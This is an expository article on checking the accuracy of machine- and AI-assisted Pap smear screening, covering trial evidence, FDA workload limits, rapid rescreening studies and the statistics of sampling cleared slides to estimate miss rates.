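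Only two of the ten lesions were in routine screening samples. The other eight came from women having smears for another reason, such as an earlier abnormality, and the US restriction on high-risk slides would probably have kept many of these away from the machine. Among routine samples, FocalPoint would have cleared 2 of 222 lesions, or 0.9%. Kitchener and colleagues conclude that the "no further review" label is very reliable, but two cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A machine that misses 3% of lesions could produce a result this low by chance.

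The true number of misses was also probably higher than ten. Most women with two negative readings did not have a colposcopy, so the trial could not detect lesions missed in both of their readings.

Rapid review was a poor check on the machine. Screeners in England routinely give negative slides this second look, which lasts about 90 seconds. In MAVARIC, it missed the four most serious cases among the slides marked "no further review", including an early invasive cancer. It flagged 26 other slides as abnormal, but none of those women had anything worse than the mildest grade of precancerous change.

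The rapid review also cost 17p per slide, more than half of the 28p the machine saved. Manual reading cost £5.29 per slide in staff time and preparation, and using FocalPoint to clear slides reduced this to £5.01, or £5.18 with the rapid review. Fully rereading a random tenth of the cleared slides would have cost about 6p per slide screened, assuming the same £2.63 of staff time as an ordinary manual reading. This would have given the laboratory an unbiased estimate of the machine's misses, though a rough one, because a tenth of the 4,569 slides would have contained on average one of the ten lesions.

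After the trial, the English screening programme approved "no further review" for use in its laboratories, according to LabMedica's *Automated cervical cancer screening technology identifies all clear samples*. The approach has since become less useful because England now tests samples for HPV first and examines cells only if the virus is present, as some US clinicians do. Most of the easy negatives that FocalPoint could safely clear therefore never become slides. The remaining slides come from women at higher risk, for whom machine clearance is more dangerous.

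### Choosing which parts of a slide a person sees

The ThinPrep Imaging System, made by Cytyc and later by Hologic, leaves the decision about each slide to a person but limits what that person usually sees. The machine scans the slide and picks 22 of about 120 fields of view, and a motorised microscope takes the cytotechnologist from one to the next. The cytotechnologist can report the slide as negative if all 22 look normal, but must examine the whole slide if anything looks abnormal. A later version of FocalPoint does the same with ten fields.

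In effect, the machine clears about 98 fields on every slide that the cytotechnologist calls negative. The 10% rule applies to these slides, but the second reading can reveal the machine's errors only if the rereader examines the whole slide. Someone who steps through the same 22 fields may notice cells that the first reader misjudged, but cannot find cells that the machine never showed.

Cytyc's product label, *Imaging System*, describes the trial behind the approval. Staff at four laboratories read slides from 9,550 women by hand and read them again with the machine 48 days later. Three pathologists settled the diagnosis whenever the two readings disagreed or both found an abnormality. When cells of uncertain significance were counted as abnormal, staff recognised 82.0% of abnormal slides with the machine and 75.6% without it. The difference ranged from 14.4 percentage points in the machine's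 favour at one laboratory to 2.8 points against it at another. For low-grade lesions or worse, there was no clear difference overall.

In the trial, the pathologists also reread a random 5% of the slides that both methods had cleared. They found cells of uncertain significance on 3 of 428, which suggests about 60 abnormal slides among all 8,550. Without this sample, the trial would have counted every slide that both methods missed as normal.

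In a separate test on 33 slides with known cancer, the 22 fields always contained cells abnormal enough to prompt a full reading. This is reassuring about obvious failures, but a machine that failed on one cancer slide in 12 would still have about a 6% chance of passing.

*Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices* (Faison, 2012) explains that cytotechnologists in the approval trials were not allowed to look outside the fields the machine selected. If they had, they might have found lesions the machine had not shown them, and the trials would have credited the machine with those finds.

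Machine-assisted reading did worse in MAVARIC than in Cytyc's trial. Across both brands of machine, both methods found 577 cases of CIN2+, manual reading found 83 that machine-assisted reading missed, and machine-assisted reading found 31 that manual reading missed. Machine-assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading. Kitchener and colleagues advised against introducing it, even though screeners could read 60–80% more slides a day with it.

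To find out why, reviewers re-examined 61 of the cases that only manual reading had found. In 46 of them, the machine had shown the abnormal cells and the screener had misinterpreted them. In the other 15, the reviewers saw no abnormality in the selected fields, so the machine had probably failed to present it. Six of those 15 were slides that FocalPoint had marked "no further review". Most of the misses were therefore screeners' errors, but the machine may have contributed to them. Some abnormal cells lay at the edge of a field, where screeners overlooked them. A person reading a whole slide moves in overlapping steps, so cells at the edge of one view are nearer the middle of the next. Screeners also found the machine-assisted work more monotonous.

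A Scottish evaluation was more favourable, concluding that the machine was safe and more efficient. It randomly assigned about 110,000 samples to manual or machine-assisted reading, and the two methods found serious abnormalities at similar rates, 1.38% and 1.45%. But each sample was read by only one method, and the laboratories measured sensitivity by how much rapid review and later checking added to the first reading. In Manchester, rapid review had missed the most serious cases among the slides that FocalPoint would have cleared. If it did the same in Scotland, both methods would have seemed more sensitive than they were. MAVARIC is stronger evidence because screeners read the same slides both ways and biopsies settled many of the disagreements, although it took place in a single laboratory.

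### The dispute over 200 slides a day

Reading 22 fields takes much less time than reading a whole slide, so the FDA set daily limits of 200 slides for ThinPrep Imaging and 170 for FocalPoint, above the usual 100. Faison explains how the agency chose these limits. During the trials, staff recorded how many slides each cytotechnologist read and for how many hours. Analysts excluded days with under four hours of reading and data from people whose accuracy had fallen. They then took an hourly rate from the 85th to 90th percentile and multiplied it by eight, without allowing for breaks.

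The product labels did not make clear that these limits depended on how often a slide needed a full reading. In the ThinPrep trial, this happened with 22% of slides. Faison estimates that a person needs 1.35 minutes for the selected fields and another 4.8 minutes for a full reading, or 6.15 minutes in all. If X slides need both and Y need only the fields, an eight-hour day allows

6.15X + 1.35Y = 480 minutes

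Reading 44 slides both ways and only the fields on the other 156 takes 481 minutes, or about eight hours, which fits the limit of 200 slides. The formula also fits FocalPoint's limit of 170 slides when 31% need a full reading, as in its trial. But if half of the slides need a full reading, 200 slides take 750 minutes, or twelve and a half hours.

Laboratories and inspectors soon counted slides in different ways. Paxton (2010) reports in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* that government inspectors used one method, while College of American Pathologists inspectors followed the label and accepted up to 200 slides. Ann Moriarty, who chaired the College's cytopathology committee, told Paxton of rumours that some employers treated 200 as a quota and would not let staff leave until they had reached it.

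In July 2010 the FDA published a simpler rule. A slide counts as half if a person looks only at the fields the machine selected, as one if the person reads it in full without the machine, and as one and a half if the person does both. A person's daily total may not exceed 100. At the ThinPrep trial's rate of full readings, the new rule allows about 139 slides a day, well below the old limit. If half of the slides need a full reading, it allows 100.

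Some laboratory staff thought the new count was too strict, since someone who has already seen the selected fields has done part of the work of reading the full slide. Moriarty, who welcomed the clarification, said that neither the formula nor the original limit of 100 had a rigorous scientific basis. She also pointed to studies in which screeners missed more as they read more slides. A laboratory could look for this effect among its own staff by comparing random rescreening results from busy and quiet days, provided the rereaders examine whole slides.

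### AI for Pap slides

Hologic's Genius system, which the FDA authorised in January 2024, photographs the whole slide and uses a neural network to pick out cells and clusters for a gallery. The gallery shows five rows of six images, grouped by type of abnormality or other finding, and the reader can call up six more in each row. An image of the whole slide appears beside it. The reader must look through the entire gallery and should go back to the glass slide if the diagnosis is uncertain. If the gallery looks normal, the reader need not search the whole-slide image, so abnormal cells outside the gallery can go unseen.

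The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm*, describes a study of 1,994 slides at four laboratories. Three teams at each laboratory read all of its slides by hand, then with the older ThinPrep machine and finally with Genius. They recognised 81.5% of high-grade lesions and cancers with Genius and 74.0% by hand, but they also raised more false alarms with Genius. For slides that the reference panel had diagnosed as cancer, the teams gave that diagnosis in 64 of 96 readings by hand and the same number with Genius. They may have called many of the others high-grade lesions, which would also have led to follow-up.

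Results varied widely between laboratories. Sensitivity for high-grade lesions and cancers rose from 54.4% to 83.8% at one but fell from 87.4% to 77.5% at another, so a hospital that relied on the average could install the system and miss more lesions than before. The teams had already seen each slide twice before reading it with Genius, which may have favoured the system, although at least two weeks separated the rounds. More than a third of the slides were abnormal, many times the proportion in ordinary screening, where readers tend to miss more abnormalities because they rarely find any.

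AI also helped readers in a more recent trial in China. Four non-expert cytopathologists recognised 85.7% of abnormal slides with an AI system guiding their attention and 71.3% without it, according to ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance vs Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026).

Some researchers favor a return to clearing slides by machine. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, which covers 0.7 million women, reports that cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the results that the AI had classified as normal. It suggests that laboratories could use the AI to exclude most women with normal cytology. The 99% figure is weak support for this, because it only shows how many of the cleared results were wrong. Judging the AI requires its miss rate, which is the share of abnormal slides that it classified as normal.

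### AI for mammograms, X-rays and retinal photographs

AI also does part of the reading in other kinds of screening, with different checks on the cases it clears. In Sweden's MASAI trial, software scored the mammograms of about 53,000 women from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10. In a control group of similar size, every mammogram got the usual two readings. The AI group had 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in it, compared with 5.0 in the control group.

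Researchers checked on the cleared women by counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative mammogram and before the next one is due. The rates, published in 2026, were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. This count covers every woman in the trial and does not depend on a second reader spotting cancer on the mammogram. But it takes about two years, and the cancers have grown by then.

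ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, issues reports on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal, with no radiologist involved. Plesner and colleagues tested it in 2023 on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a miss rate of 0.9%, and cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones. Its 130 cleared X-rays included ten missed cases, or nearly 8%. The miss rate was low, but missed cases made up a high share of the cleared X-rays because most of the patients had something abnormal. Pap screening usually shows the reverse pattern. Before the software works alone, Oxipit has hospitals try it on old X-rays and then has radiologists check its reports. These checks can reveal a poor fit at the start, but detecting a decline after a hospital changes its equipment or begins to see different patients requires radiologists to keep reading some of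 the cleared X-rays.

In 2018, the FDA authorised a system that examines retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease in ordinary doctors' offices and gives a result without a specialist. Patients with a negative result are told to return in 12 months. As with annual Pap tests, the repeat offers another chance to catch a slowly developing disease. But if the same software reads the new photographs, it may miss the same kind of damage again.

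## Choosing which cleared cases to rescreen

Most laboratories don't have time to read every cleared slide twice in full, so they have to choose which ones to rescreen. The simplest method is a uniform random sample, in which every cleared slide has the same chance of selection. A laboratory can also concentrate on slides from high-risk women, or look at every cleared slide for about a minute instead of rereading a few in full. Some laboratories do this quick check before the main screening, when nobody yet knows which slides are abnormal.

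Studies of Pap smears have compared these methods, mostly by counting the missed cases each one finds. Uniform random sampling usually finds the fewest, but its results are the easiest to convert into a miss rate.

### A quick look at every cleared slide

When Wales started its national screening programme in 1999, all Welsh laboratories and 96% of English ones were already using quick rescreening, according to *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh programme. Official advice was to spend 60 seconds on every slide the first screener had called negative or inadequate, rather than reread 10% of the negatives at normal speed.

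The most thorough test, reported by Amaral, Santos and colleagues (2003) in *Revisão rápida de esfregaços cervicais como método de garantia interna de qualidade*, used 2,750 smears cleared by a Brazilian university laboratory that handled about 21,000 a month. A senior cytotechnologist looked at each smear for one timed minute, covering at least 40 fields of view. A second senior cytotechnologist fully reread about a tenth of them, chosen at random. Two pathologists then independently read all 2,750, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. Most comparisons don't include a full reading by pathologists, so researchers can't count the cases that every method missed.

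The pathologists found 84 missed cases. The quick look had caught 62 of them (74%), including all six high-grade lesions, and most of those it overlooked were slides with cells of uncertain significance. The random sample contained 12 missed cases, but the cytotechnologist who reread it recognised only six.

Other researchers compared the two methods without having pathologists reread everything:

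- Baker, Melcher and Smith (1995), in a study of 117,890 negative smears, found 161 missed cases with a quick look and 26 with a 10% random sample. These counts appear in the discussion by Amaral and colleagues.
- Manrique, Amaral and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluation of 100% rapid rescreening of negative cervical smears*, had six cytologists work without knowing each other's results, and none of them saw the same slide twice. Among 2,887 negatives, the quick look found 42 missed cases and a random 289 slides yielded one.
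- Utagawa, Shirata and colleagues (2008), in *Performance of 3 Methods for Quality Control for Gynecologic Cytology Diagnoses*, found 77 abnormal slides among 3,067 negatives with a quick look. Full rereading of 370 of the slides found 22.

A random sample represents all the cleared slides, so its result can be scaled up and compared with what the quick look found. The figure for Baker and colleagues assumes that their random sample came from the same smears.

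| Study | Cleared slides | Missed cases found by quick look | Missed cases found in random sample | Random sample scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | 117,890 | 161 | 26 | 260 |
| Amaral and colleagues | 2,750 | 62 | 6 | 63 |
| Manrique and colleagues | 2,887 | 42 | 1 | 10 |
| Utagawa and colleagues | 3,067 | 77 | 22 | 182 |

In the first and last rows, the estimate from fully reading a sample is much higher than the number of missed cases the quick look found. If those estimates are right, the quick look caught about 62% of missed cases in Baker's study and 42% in Utagawa's. The Utagawa figure is rough because the paper's tables are inconsistent about some final diagnoses. The Manrique estimate of 10 must be too low, since the quick look alone found 42. Even with a perfect rereader, a random tenth of the slides would include one or none of 42 missed cases about 7% of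 the time. The true number in Amaral's study was 84, so the estimate of 63 was also too low, although it was close to the 62. The sample happened to contain more missed cases than expected, but the rereader overlooked enough of them to bring the estimate below the true number.

In *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing. A metaanalysis*, Arbyn and Schenck pooled 14 studies of quick looks. On average, a quick look found abnormalities on 0.18% of slides and high-grade lesions on 0.02%. They also pooled seven sets of results from fully rereading random samples. A quick look at every slide would find 4.7 times as many missed cases as fully rereading a random 10%, and 7.9 times as many high-grade lesions.

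These ratios also imply that the quick look finds about 47% of the cases a full reading would. If fully rereading a tenth of the slides finds 1/4.7 as many cases as the quick look, fully rereading all of them would find 10/4.7, or about 2.1 times as many. The same calculation gives about 79% for high-grade lesions. The quick look finds more than the one-tenth rereading because it covers ten times as many slides. A laboratory that treated the quick look's count as its total number of misses would report only about half of them.

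The quick look may also save time, depending on how long it takes. If 1,000 cleared slides each get a one-minute look, and a full reading takes 4.8 minutes, the quick look finds 1.8 missed cases. Arbyn and Schenck's figures imply that about 20 slides would also need a full reading. The total is about 10 hours per missed case found, against about 21 hours with a random sample. But when Utagawa and colleagues timed the whole job, including changing slides and writing down results, a "60-second" look took between one and a half and just over four minutes. At two and a half minutes per slide, the quick look would take about 24 hours per missed case. Full readings need some handling time too, so the two methods might then take about the same time per missed case.

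The best length for the look is less well established. Farrell and colleagues (1997) tried looks of 30 seconds to two minutes on about 8,800 smears. Among 2,925 smears viewed for one minute, they found 21 missed cases, 12 of them low-grade lesions or worse.

Utagawa and colleagues also raise an ethical objection to the random sample, asking why only 10% of women should receive this extra care. The objection is weaker if the purpose is to measure misses, because every later patient benefits if the laboratory acts on the results.

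### A quick look before the main screening

A quick look catches more of the abnormal smears that the main screening misses if it comes before that screening rather than after. Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues (2011), in *Improvement in the routine screening of cervical smears*, followed 12,208 smears over 27 months. Staff gave every smear a quick look before the main screening, and gave those called negative or unsatisfactory another quick look afterwards. The main screening missed 244 abnormal smears, of which the early look had flagged 220 and the later look flagged 140.

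Eurocytology, a European training site, suggests that the early look is more interesting and rewarding because there are more abnormal cells to find. In the study, about one smear in 14 was abnormal before the main screening, compared with about one in 47 of those left for the later look.

The early look's true success rate was probably lower than 220 out of 244. It flagged 75.6% of all abnormal smears but 90.2% of those that the main screening missed, even though the missed ones should have been harder to spot. This is probably because the researchers learned of a missed case only if one of the quick looks flagged it, so the 244 exclude any that all three readings missed. Leaving those out inflates the success rate of both quick looks, but it doesn't explain why the early one found 80 more cases.

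*Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review* (Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues, 2008), an earlier study of 6,135 smears, compared the early look with two ways of rereading negatives in full. The early look found 132 missed cases, a selection based on clinical risk found 32 and a 10% random sample found seven. The early look took as much time as the risk-based selection and twice as much as the random sample, so it found about four times as many missed cases per hour as the risk-based selection and nine times as many as the random sample. It raised the share of abnormal smears that the laboratory recognised from 71.3% to 92.2%.

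An early look also lets a laboratory measure the quick look's sensitivity. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, explain that the abnormal slides caught by the main screening serve as controls. If the main screening finds 100 abnormal slides and the early look had flagged 65 of them, the early look's sensitivity is about 65%, and the laboratory can allow for this when it estimates its misses. A later look lacks these controls because the 100 slides have already gone to the pathologist. If it finds three missed cases in the remaining pile, the laboratory can't tell whether there were three or ten.

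The method only works if the two readings are independent. At the Montreal laboratory that Renshaw and colleagues studied, the first person took a quick look at the slide, wrote the result on a separate worksheet, and left no mark on the slide. A second person then screened the whole slide without seeing that result. If only the quick look had raised a concern, the first person marked the suspicious cells and the slide went to a pathologist.

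### Whether quick looks improve quality reliably

In *Automated Cytology Workload*, Gill (2012) told the US government's advisory committee on laboratory rules that quick looks do not improve screening "measurably, reproducibly, and sustainably".

The Pap studies contradict the first part of this. Amaral's pathologists confirmed 62 abnormal slides that the laboratory had been about to leave as negative. In Arbyn and Schenck's meta-analysis, the confidence interval for the extra yield runs from 0.14% to 0.21% of slides, well above zero. But the average gain is small relative to all the abnormal slides a laboratory sees. *Metaanalysis of the accuracy of rapid prescreening relative to full screening* (Arbyn, Schenck and colleagues, 2002) pooled six studies of early looks and found that only 2.8% of abnormal slides were caught by the early look alone (confidence interval 0.0% to 5.8%).

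Gill's point about reproducibility is stronger. Quick looks found missed cases on 0.14% of cleared slides in Baker's study and 2.5% in Utagawa's, an eighteenfold difference. The difference depends partly on how many cases the first screeners missed and whether the researchers counted cells of uncertain significance. The gain is bound to be largest where the main screening is poor, and in both Tavares studies that screening recognised less than three-quarters of abnormal smears. The favourable results are also less independent than they seem, because Amaral and Zeferino co-wrote four of the comparisons (Amaral's, Manrique's and both by Tavares).

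Frable, Pedigo and colleagues (2012) reached the opposite conclusion at a US hospital laboratory. In *Rapid prescreen of cervical liquid-based cytology preparations*, they prescreened 712 slides for one minute each and found this less reliable than the laboratory's usual programme, which reread 10% of negatives plus all negatives from women with earlier abnormalities. They put the prescreen's error rate at 7.0%, while the usual programme found missed cases on 0.9% of the slides it reread.

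These two percentages measure different kinds of error, so they do not support the conclusion. The 7.0% counts abnormalities that the early look missed but the main screening then caught, so those misses did not harm the patients. The 0.9% counts abnormalities that the main screening missed. The early look's value as a check depends on how many abnormal slides it caught that the main screening then cleared. Frable's result does show that a one-minute look cannot replace the main screening, since it passed 17 slides on which the main screening reported low-grade lesions.

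There is little evidence that the gains last. In Montreal, the sensitivity of the main screening rose from 85% to 88% between two consecutive eight-month periods with routine early looks. Brimo, Renshaw and colleagues (2009), in *Improvement in the routine screening performance of cytotechnologists over time*, examined 11 staff members individually over two such periods. It is hard to know whether the early looks caused the improvement without a comparable laboratory that didn't use them. The number of staff in the calculation also changed, from 11 to 15.

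Working conditions matter too. Amaral's reviewers had at least 15 years' experience and two months' training in the technique, did their quick looks first thing in the day and stopped at 40 slides. Arbyn and colleagues found that sensitivity rose with longer looks and fell with heavier workloads. In the MAVARIC trial, the quick review did poorly. A quick look is a useful extra chance to catch missed cases, but a laboratory shouldn't assume it will perform as well as it did in someone else's study.

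### Concentrating on high-risk cases

High-risk women have more lesions, so even if screeners miss the same proportion in every group, more of the missed cases will be among high-risk slides. *Percentages of cervical cytologic diagnoses as a quality assurance method* (1998) applied this reasoning to slides from 11 clinical sources. The researchers reread all the negatives from sources where more than 20% of slides were abnormal, and 5% of the negatives from the other sources. The "false negative fraction" was 5.9% in this sample, compared with 3% in a random 10% of all negatives.

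CDC reports a similar contrast at a state laboratory. Rereading found missed cases on 0.7% of a random sample of negative slides, 1.5% of negative slides from a high-risk population, and 13.6% of earlier slides from women who later had a serious diagnosis. The last rate is almost 20 times the first, so using it to judge the laboratory's general performance would make the laboratory look far worse than the random sample suggests.

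Clinical risk does not always predict where missed cases will be. Manrique and colleagues reread 690 slides selected by clinical criteria and found eight missed cases. These slides made up 24% of the negatives, and a random sample of the same size would have included about ten of the 42 cases that the quick look found. In Baker's study, the rate of missed cases did not differ significantly between clinically selected slides and the random sample. This may be because screeners take more care with a slide when the request form mentions an earlier abnormality.

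Risk criteria can also lose their value as other tests improve. In *Rescreening of high-risk HPV positive Papanicolaou tests initially screened as negative*, Narkcham and Thrall (2021) examined 3,618 negative smears with follow-up biopsies from women who had tested positive for HPV. They concluded that rereading such smears had a low yield now that laboratories can identify which type of HPV a woman has.

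A laboratory that rereads only high-risk slides learns nothing about the rest. In the earlier example, a laboratory recognises 2,000 abnormal slides and misses 500. Suppose 200 of the missed slides are from high-risk women. Even if the laboratory rereads every high-risk negative perfectly, it will find only those 200 and calculate a miss rate of 200/2,200, or 9%, instead of 20%. It cannot assume that low-risk slides have the same missed share, because it chose the high-risk slides for being different.

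If a supervisor uses personal judgement to pick slides that "look worth checking", every slide may have some chance of selection, but nobody knows what that chance is. Each missed case found this way could represent two other missed cases or two hundred.

### Weighting each missed case

A laboratory can concentrate on high-risk slides and still estimate its miss rate if it gives every cleared slide a known chance of selection above zero. Each missed case it finds then counts as 1 divided by its sampling probability:

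estimated missed cases = sum of (1 ÷ sampling probability) over all missed cases found

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It works because the weight exactly offsets the chance of being left out. A missed case with a 5% chance of selection enters the sample one time in 20 and counts as 20 when it does, so on average it contributes one to the total. Weighting can't correct for missed cases that have no chance of selection, because they never enter the sample.

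In this example, the same laboratory has cleared 98,000 slides, 8,000 of them from high-risk women. It rereads half of the high-risk slides and 5% of the others. For simplicity, we assume that the rereaders recognise every abnormal slide and that the sample contains exactly the expected number of them.

| | High-risk slides | Other slides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 8,000 | 90,000 | 98,000 |
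| Sampling probability | 50% | 5% | |
| Reread | 4,000 | 4,500 | 8,500 |
| Missed cases found | 100 | 15 | 115 |
| Weight of each | 2 | 20 | |
| Estimated missed cases | 200 | 300 | 500 |

The weighted estimate is 100 × 2 + 15 × 20 = 500 missed cases, which gives the correct miss rate of 20%. Without the weights, the laboratory would apply the sample's rate of 115 missed cases in 8,500 slides (1.35%) to all 98,000 and estimate about 1,330 missed cases, for a miss rate of 40%.

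A uniform random sample of 8,500 slides would also give an estimate of about 500, but it would find only about 43 missed cases instead of 115. The weighted design is almost as precise, with a typical error of about 77 cases, against 73 for the uniform sample. The estimate becomes less precise if the laboratory samples too few slides from the low-risk group. At a sampling probability of 0.5%, each missed case found in that group would add 200 to the estimate.

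The same weights correct the distortion that high-risk slides cause in the US 10% sample. Suppose a laboratory has cleared 980 slides, 50 of them high-risk, and rereads 25 of the high-risk slides and 73 of the others. If it picks slides at random within each group, each missed case it finds counts as 2 if the slide was high-risk and as 930/73, or about 12.7, if it was not. The laboratory only needs to record each slide's group and the size of each group.

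A slide's sampling probability has to account for every way it could enter the sample. If a laboratory draws 5% of all its slides and then separately draws 50% of the high-risk ones, a high-risk slide has a 0.95 × 0.5, or 47.5%, chance of being missed by both draws, so its sampling probability is 52.5%. A slide added because of a complaint or a later diagnosis should be reread, but it should be excluded from the estimate unless a random draw had also picked it.

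Researchers can use the same design with patients instead of slides. In *Inclusion of HPV testing in routine cervical cancer screening*, a German study of 8,466 women, doctors invited every woman with an abnormal smear or a positive HPV test to have a colposcopy, along with a random 5% of those who were negative on both. If everyone invited attends, each serious lesion found in the random 5% represents about 20 among all women with two negative tests. If only half attend, the chance of being examined falls to 2.5%, and counting each lesion as 40 is correct only if the women who stayed away were as likely to have a lesion as those who attended.

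### Keeping the selection unpredictable

Screeners who know which slides the laboratory will reread can take extra care over them, so US guidance has laboratories keep the selection secret. It is safest to draw the sample after the screener has recorded the result, using random numbers the screener cannot see. US laboratories have to finish rereading the selected cases before reporting them, so they could draw the sample at the end of each day.

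Amaral's laboratory randomized only part of the selection. Each day, staff drew one cytotechnologist by lot and took the first 40 smears that person had cleared the day before. Nobody could know in advance whose work would be checked, but a cytotechnologist who learned the procedure could take less care after the first 40 negatives of the day. Even if nobody did, the sample would leave out any misses caused by fatigue late in the day. Drawing 40 at random from the whole day's negatives would have avoided both problems.

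Selection can be unpredictable even when some slides are more likely to be chosen than others. Screeners may know that half of the high-risk slides will be reread, as long as they do not know which half. But they may take less care with low-risk slides if they learn that these are very unlikely to be reread. Utagawa and colleagues suggest that random rereading helps keep screeners attentive during monotonous work. This effect can only apply to slides that screeners think someone might check.

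If the manufacturer or laboratory knows which slides will be used to judge the machine, it can tune the settings to do well on those slides without necessarily improving results on others. The effect is much the same as a person taking more care when watched. Drawing new random samples from current work prevents this.

### Drawing from everything that was cleared

The sample must come from a complete list of cleared cases, including those that a machine removed before any person saw them. If a laboratory draws only from slides that cytotechnologists signed off, the machine can get worse without affecting the measured miss rate.

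Suppose 2,500 abnormal slides enter a laboratory and the machine clears 60 of them. People read the other 2,440 and miss 440. A sample of the slides that people cleared gives a miss rate of 440/2,440, or 18%, while the true rate for the whole laboratory is 20%. If a change in staining then makes the machine clear 300 abnormal slides, people see the remaining 2,200 and still miss 18% of them, about 397. The laboratory's true miss rate rises to 697/2,500, or 28%, but the sample still gives 18%.

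Sampling machine-cleared slides as a separate group, with a known probability, solves this problem. If the machine clears 25,000 slides, rereading 5% of them adds 1,250 slides to the laboratory's work. The laboratory would expect to find about three missed cases among them before the change in staining and 15 after it. Keeping the group separate also lets the laboratory tell whether the machine or the staff are responsible for a rise in the overall miss rate.

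Cases can be left off the list for more ordinary reasons. The Montreal laboratory excluded smears from its colposcopy and oncology clinics from the early look because a pathologist always reviewed them anyway. That was sensible, but it means the 85% and 88% sensitivities apply only to routine screening. Slides that the first screener calls inadequate can also be left out, since they are neither flagged as abnormal nor cleared as negative. Wales included them in its quick second look.

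## How many cleared cases to rescreen

The number of cleared cases a laboratory should rescreen depends on whether it wants to catch missed cases or measure its miss rate. The proportion of missed cases it catches depends on the share of cleared slides it rereads. Measuring the miss rate depends on how many missed cases it finds, so a laboratory with few slides has to reread a larger share of them. US law sets the same 10% minimum for both purposes and for laboratories of almost every size.

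### How many missed cases a sample catches

A second reading corrects a missed case only if the slide enters the sample and the rereader then recognises the abnormality. For a uniform random sample,

share of missed cases caught = sampling rate × reader sensitivity

where reader sensitivity is the chance that a reader who is given an abnormal slide recognises it. Suppose a laboratory has cleared 100,000 slides, and 500 of them are missed cases. A 10% sample contains about 50 of the 500. If reader sensitivity is 70%, the rereaders recognise about 35 and the laboratory corrects those reports. The other 465 women keep a wrong result, 450 of them because nobody reread their slides and 15 because the rereader overlooked the same cells.

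Even 35 may be too high. Renshaw and colleagues cite a measured sensitivity of only 30% for rescreening, which would reduce the number caught to 15.

By the same formula, the laboratory would have to reread 71% of its cleared slides (0.5 ÷ 0.7) to catch half of its missed cases. Rereading every cleared slide would still leave 150 missed cases uncorrected.

### How precise the estimate is

To estimate the total number of missed cases, the laboratory divides the number it found by the share it expected to catch. In the example, 35 ÷ (0.10 × 0.70) = 500. But the count of 35 depended partly on chance, and another random sample of the same slides might have yielded 28 or 43.

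When missed cases are rare, the number found approximately follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. The square root of 35 is about 6, so roughly two-thirds of such samples would find between 29 and 41 missed cases. The 95% confidence interval for a count of 35 is 24.4 to 48.7. Dividing both ends by 0.07 gives a range of roughly 350 to 700 missed cases.

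If the laboratory had recognised 2,000 abnormal slides at the first reading, its estimated miss rate would be 20%, with an interval from 15% to 26%. It could be confident that its rate was above the 5% that CDC considers achievable, but not whether it was above or below the 20% at which CDC suggests an investigation. The interval also accounts only for sampling error. If reader sensitivity were 50%, the estimate from the same 35 would be 700 missed cases.

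Precision depends almost entirely on the number of missed cases found, as long as the sample is a small part of all cleared slides:

| Missed cases found | Lower end of 95% interval | Upper end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.27 × estimate | 2.6 × estimate |
| 10 | 0.48 × estimate | 1.8 × estimate |
| 35 | 0.70 × estimate | 1.4 × estimate |
| 100 | 0.81 × estimate | 1.2 × estimate |
| 400 | 0.90 × estimate | 1.1 × estimate |

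Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many readings. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives a formula for choosing the number in advance. For a large population it comes to

readings needed = 1.96² × (1 − P) ÷ (E² × P)

where P is the share of readings expected to find something and E is the acceptable error as a fraction of P. Stevenson's example is a survey for brucellosis, a bacterial infection, in cattle. If about 15% of the animals carry signs of infection, a survey needs 545 of them to be 95% certain of an estimate within a fifth of the true value, or between 12% and 18%. In the Pap example, only 0.35% of readings find a missed case (0.5% × 70%). The same relative precision then takes about 27,000 readings, 50 times as many as for the cattle.

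Stevenson warns that people often confuse relative error with absolute error. A laboratory that wants to know a 20% miss rate "to within 20%" might mean between 16% and 24% (relative error) or between 0% and 40% (absolute error). The second range takes far fewer readings to establish, but it is too wide to be of almost any use.

These formulas assume that each slide drawn is independent of the others. That isn't true if a laboratory draws slides in batches from one person, because a tired or poorly trained screener may miss several cases on the same day. Stevenson's correction multiplies the sample size by a design effect:

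design effect = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

In this formula, b is the number of slides in each batch, and ρ measures how alike slides in the same batch are, with 0 meaning they are no more alike than any two slides. The Brazilian laboratory in Amaral's study took 40 slides at a time from one cytotechnologist. Even if ρ were only 0.01, the design effect would be 1.39, and the laboratory would need 39% more readings than if it had drawn slides from across all its staff.

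### What it means to find nothing

A small sample will often contain no missed cases at all. To see how often, call the missed share of cleared cases q and reader sensitivity s. Each reading of a randomly drawn slide has a chance q × s of revealing a missed case, so it has a chance 1 − qs of revealing none. For n independent readings, the chance that every one of them reveals nothing is (1 − qs)ⁿ. Therefore,

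chance of finding at least one missed case = 1 − (1 − qs)ⁿ

A laboratory that clears 5,000 slides a year and misses cases at the same rate as the large one would have 25 missed cases a year. Rereading 500 slides would find 1.75 of them on average. The chance of finding none is (1 − 0.0035)⁵⁰⁰, or about 17%, so the laboratory's records would show no errors in roughly one year in six.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the missed share when a sample finds no missed cases. With a perfect reader, the limit is the missed share q that would produce such a sample 5% of the time, so (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 and q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. When q is small, the limit is approximately 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − q) is about −q. Statisticians call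 this the rule of three. If the reader is imperfect, the approximate limit is 3/(n × s).

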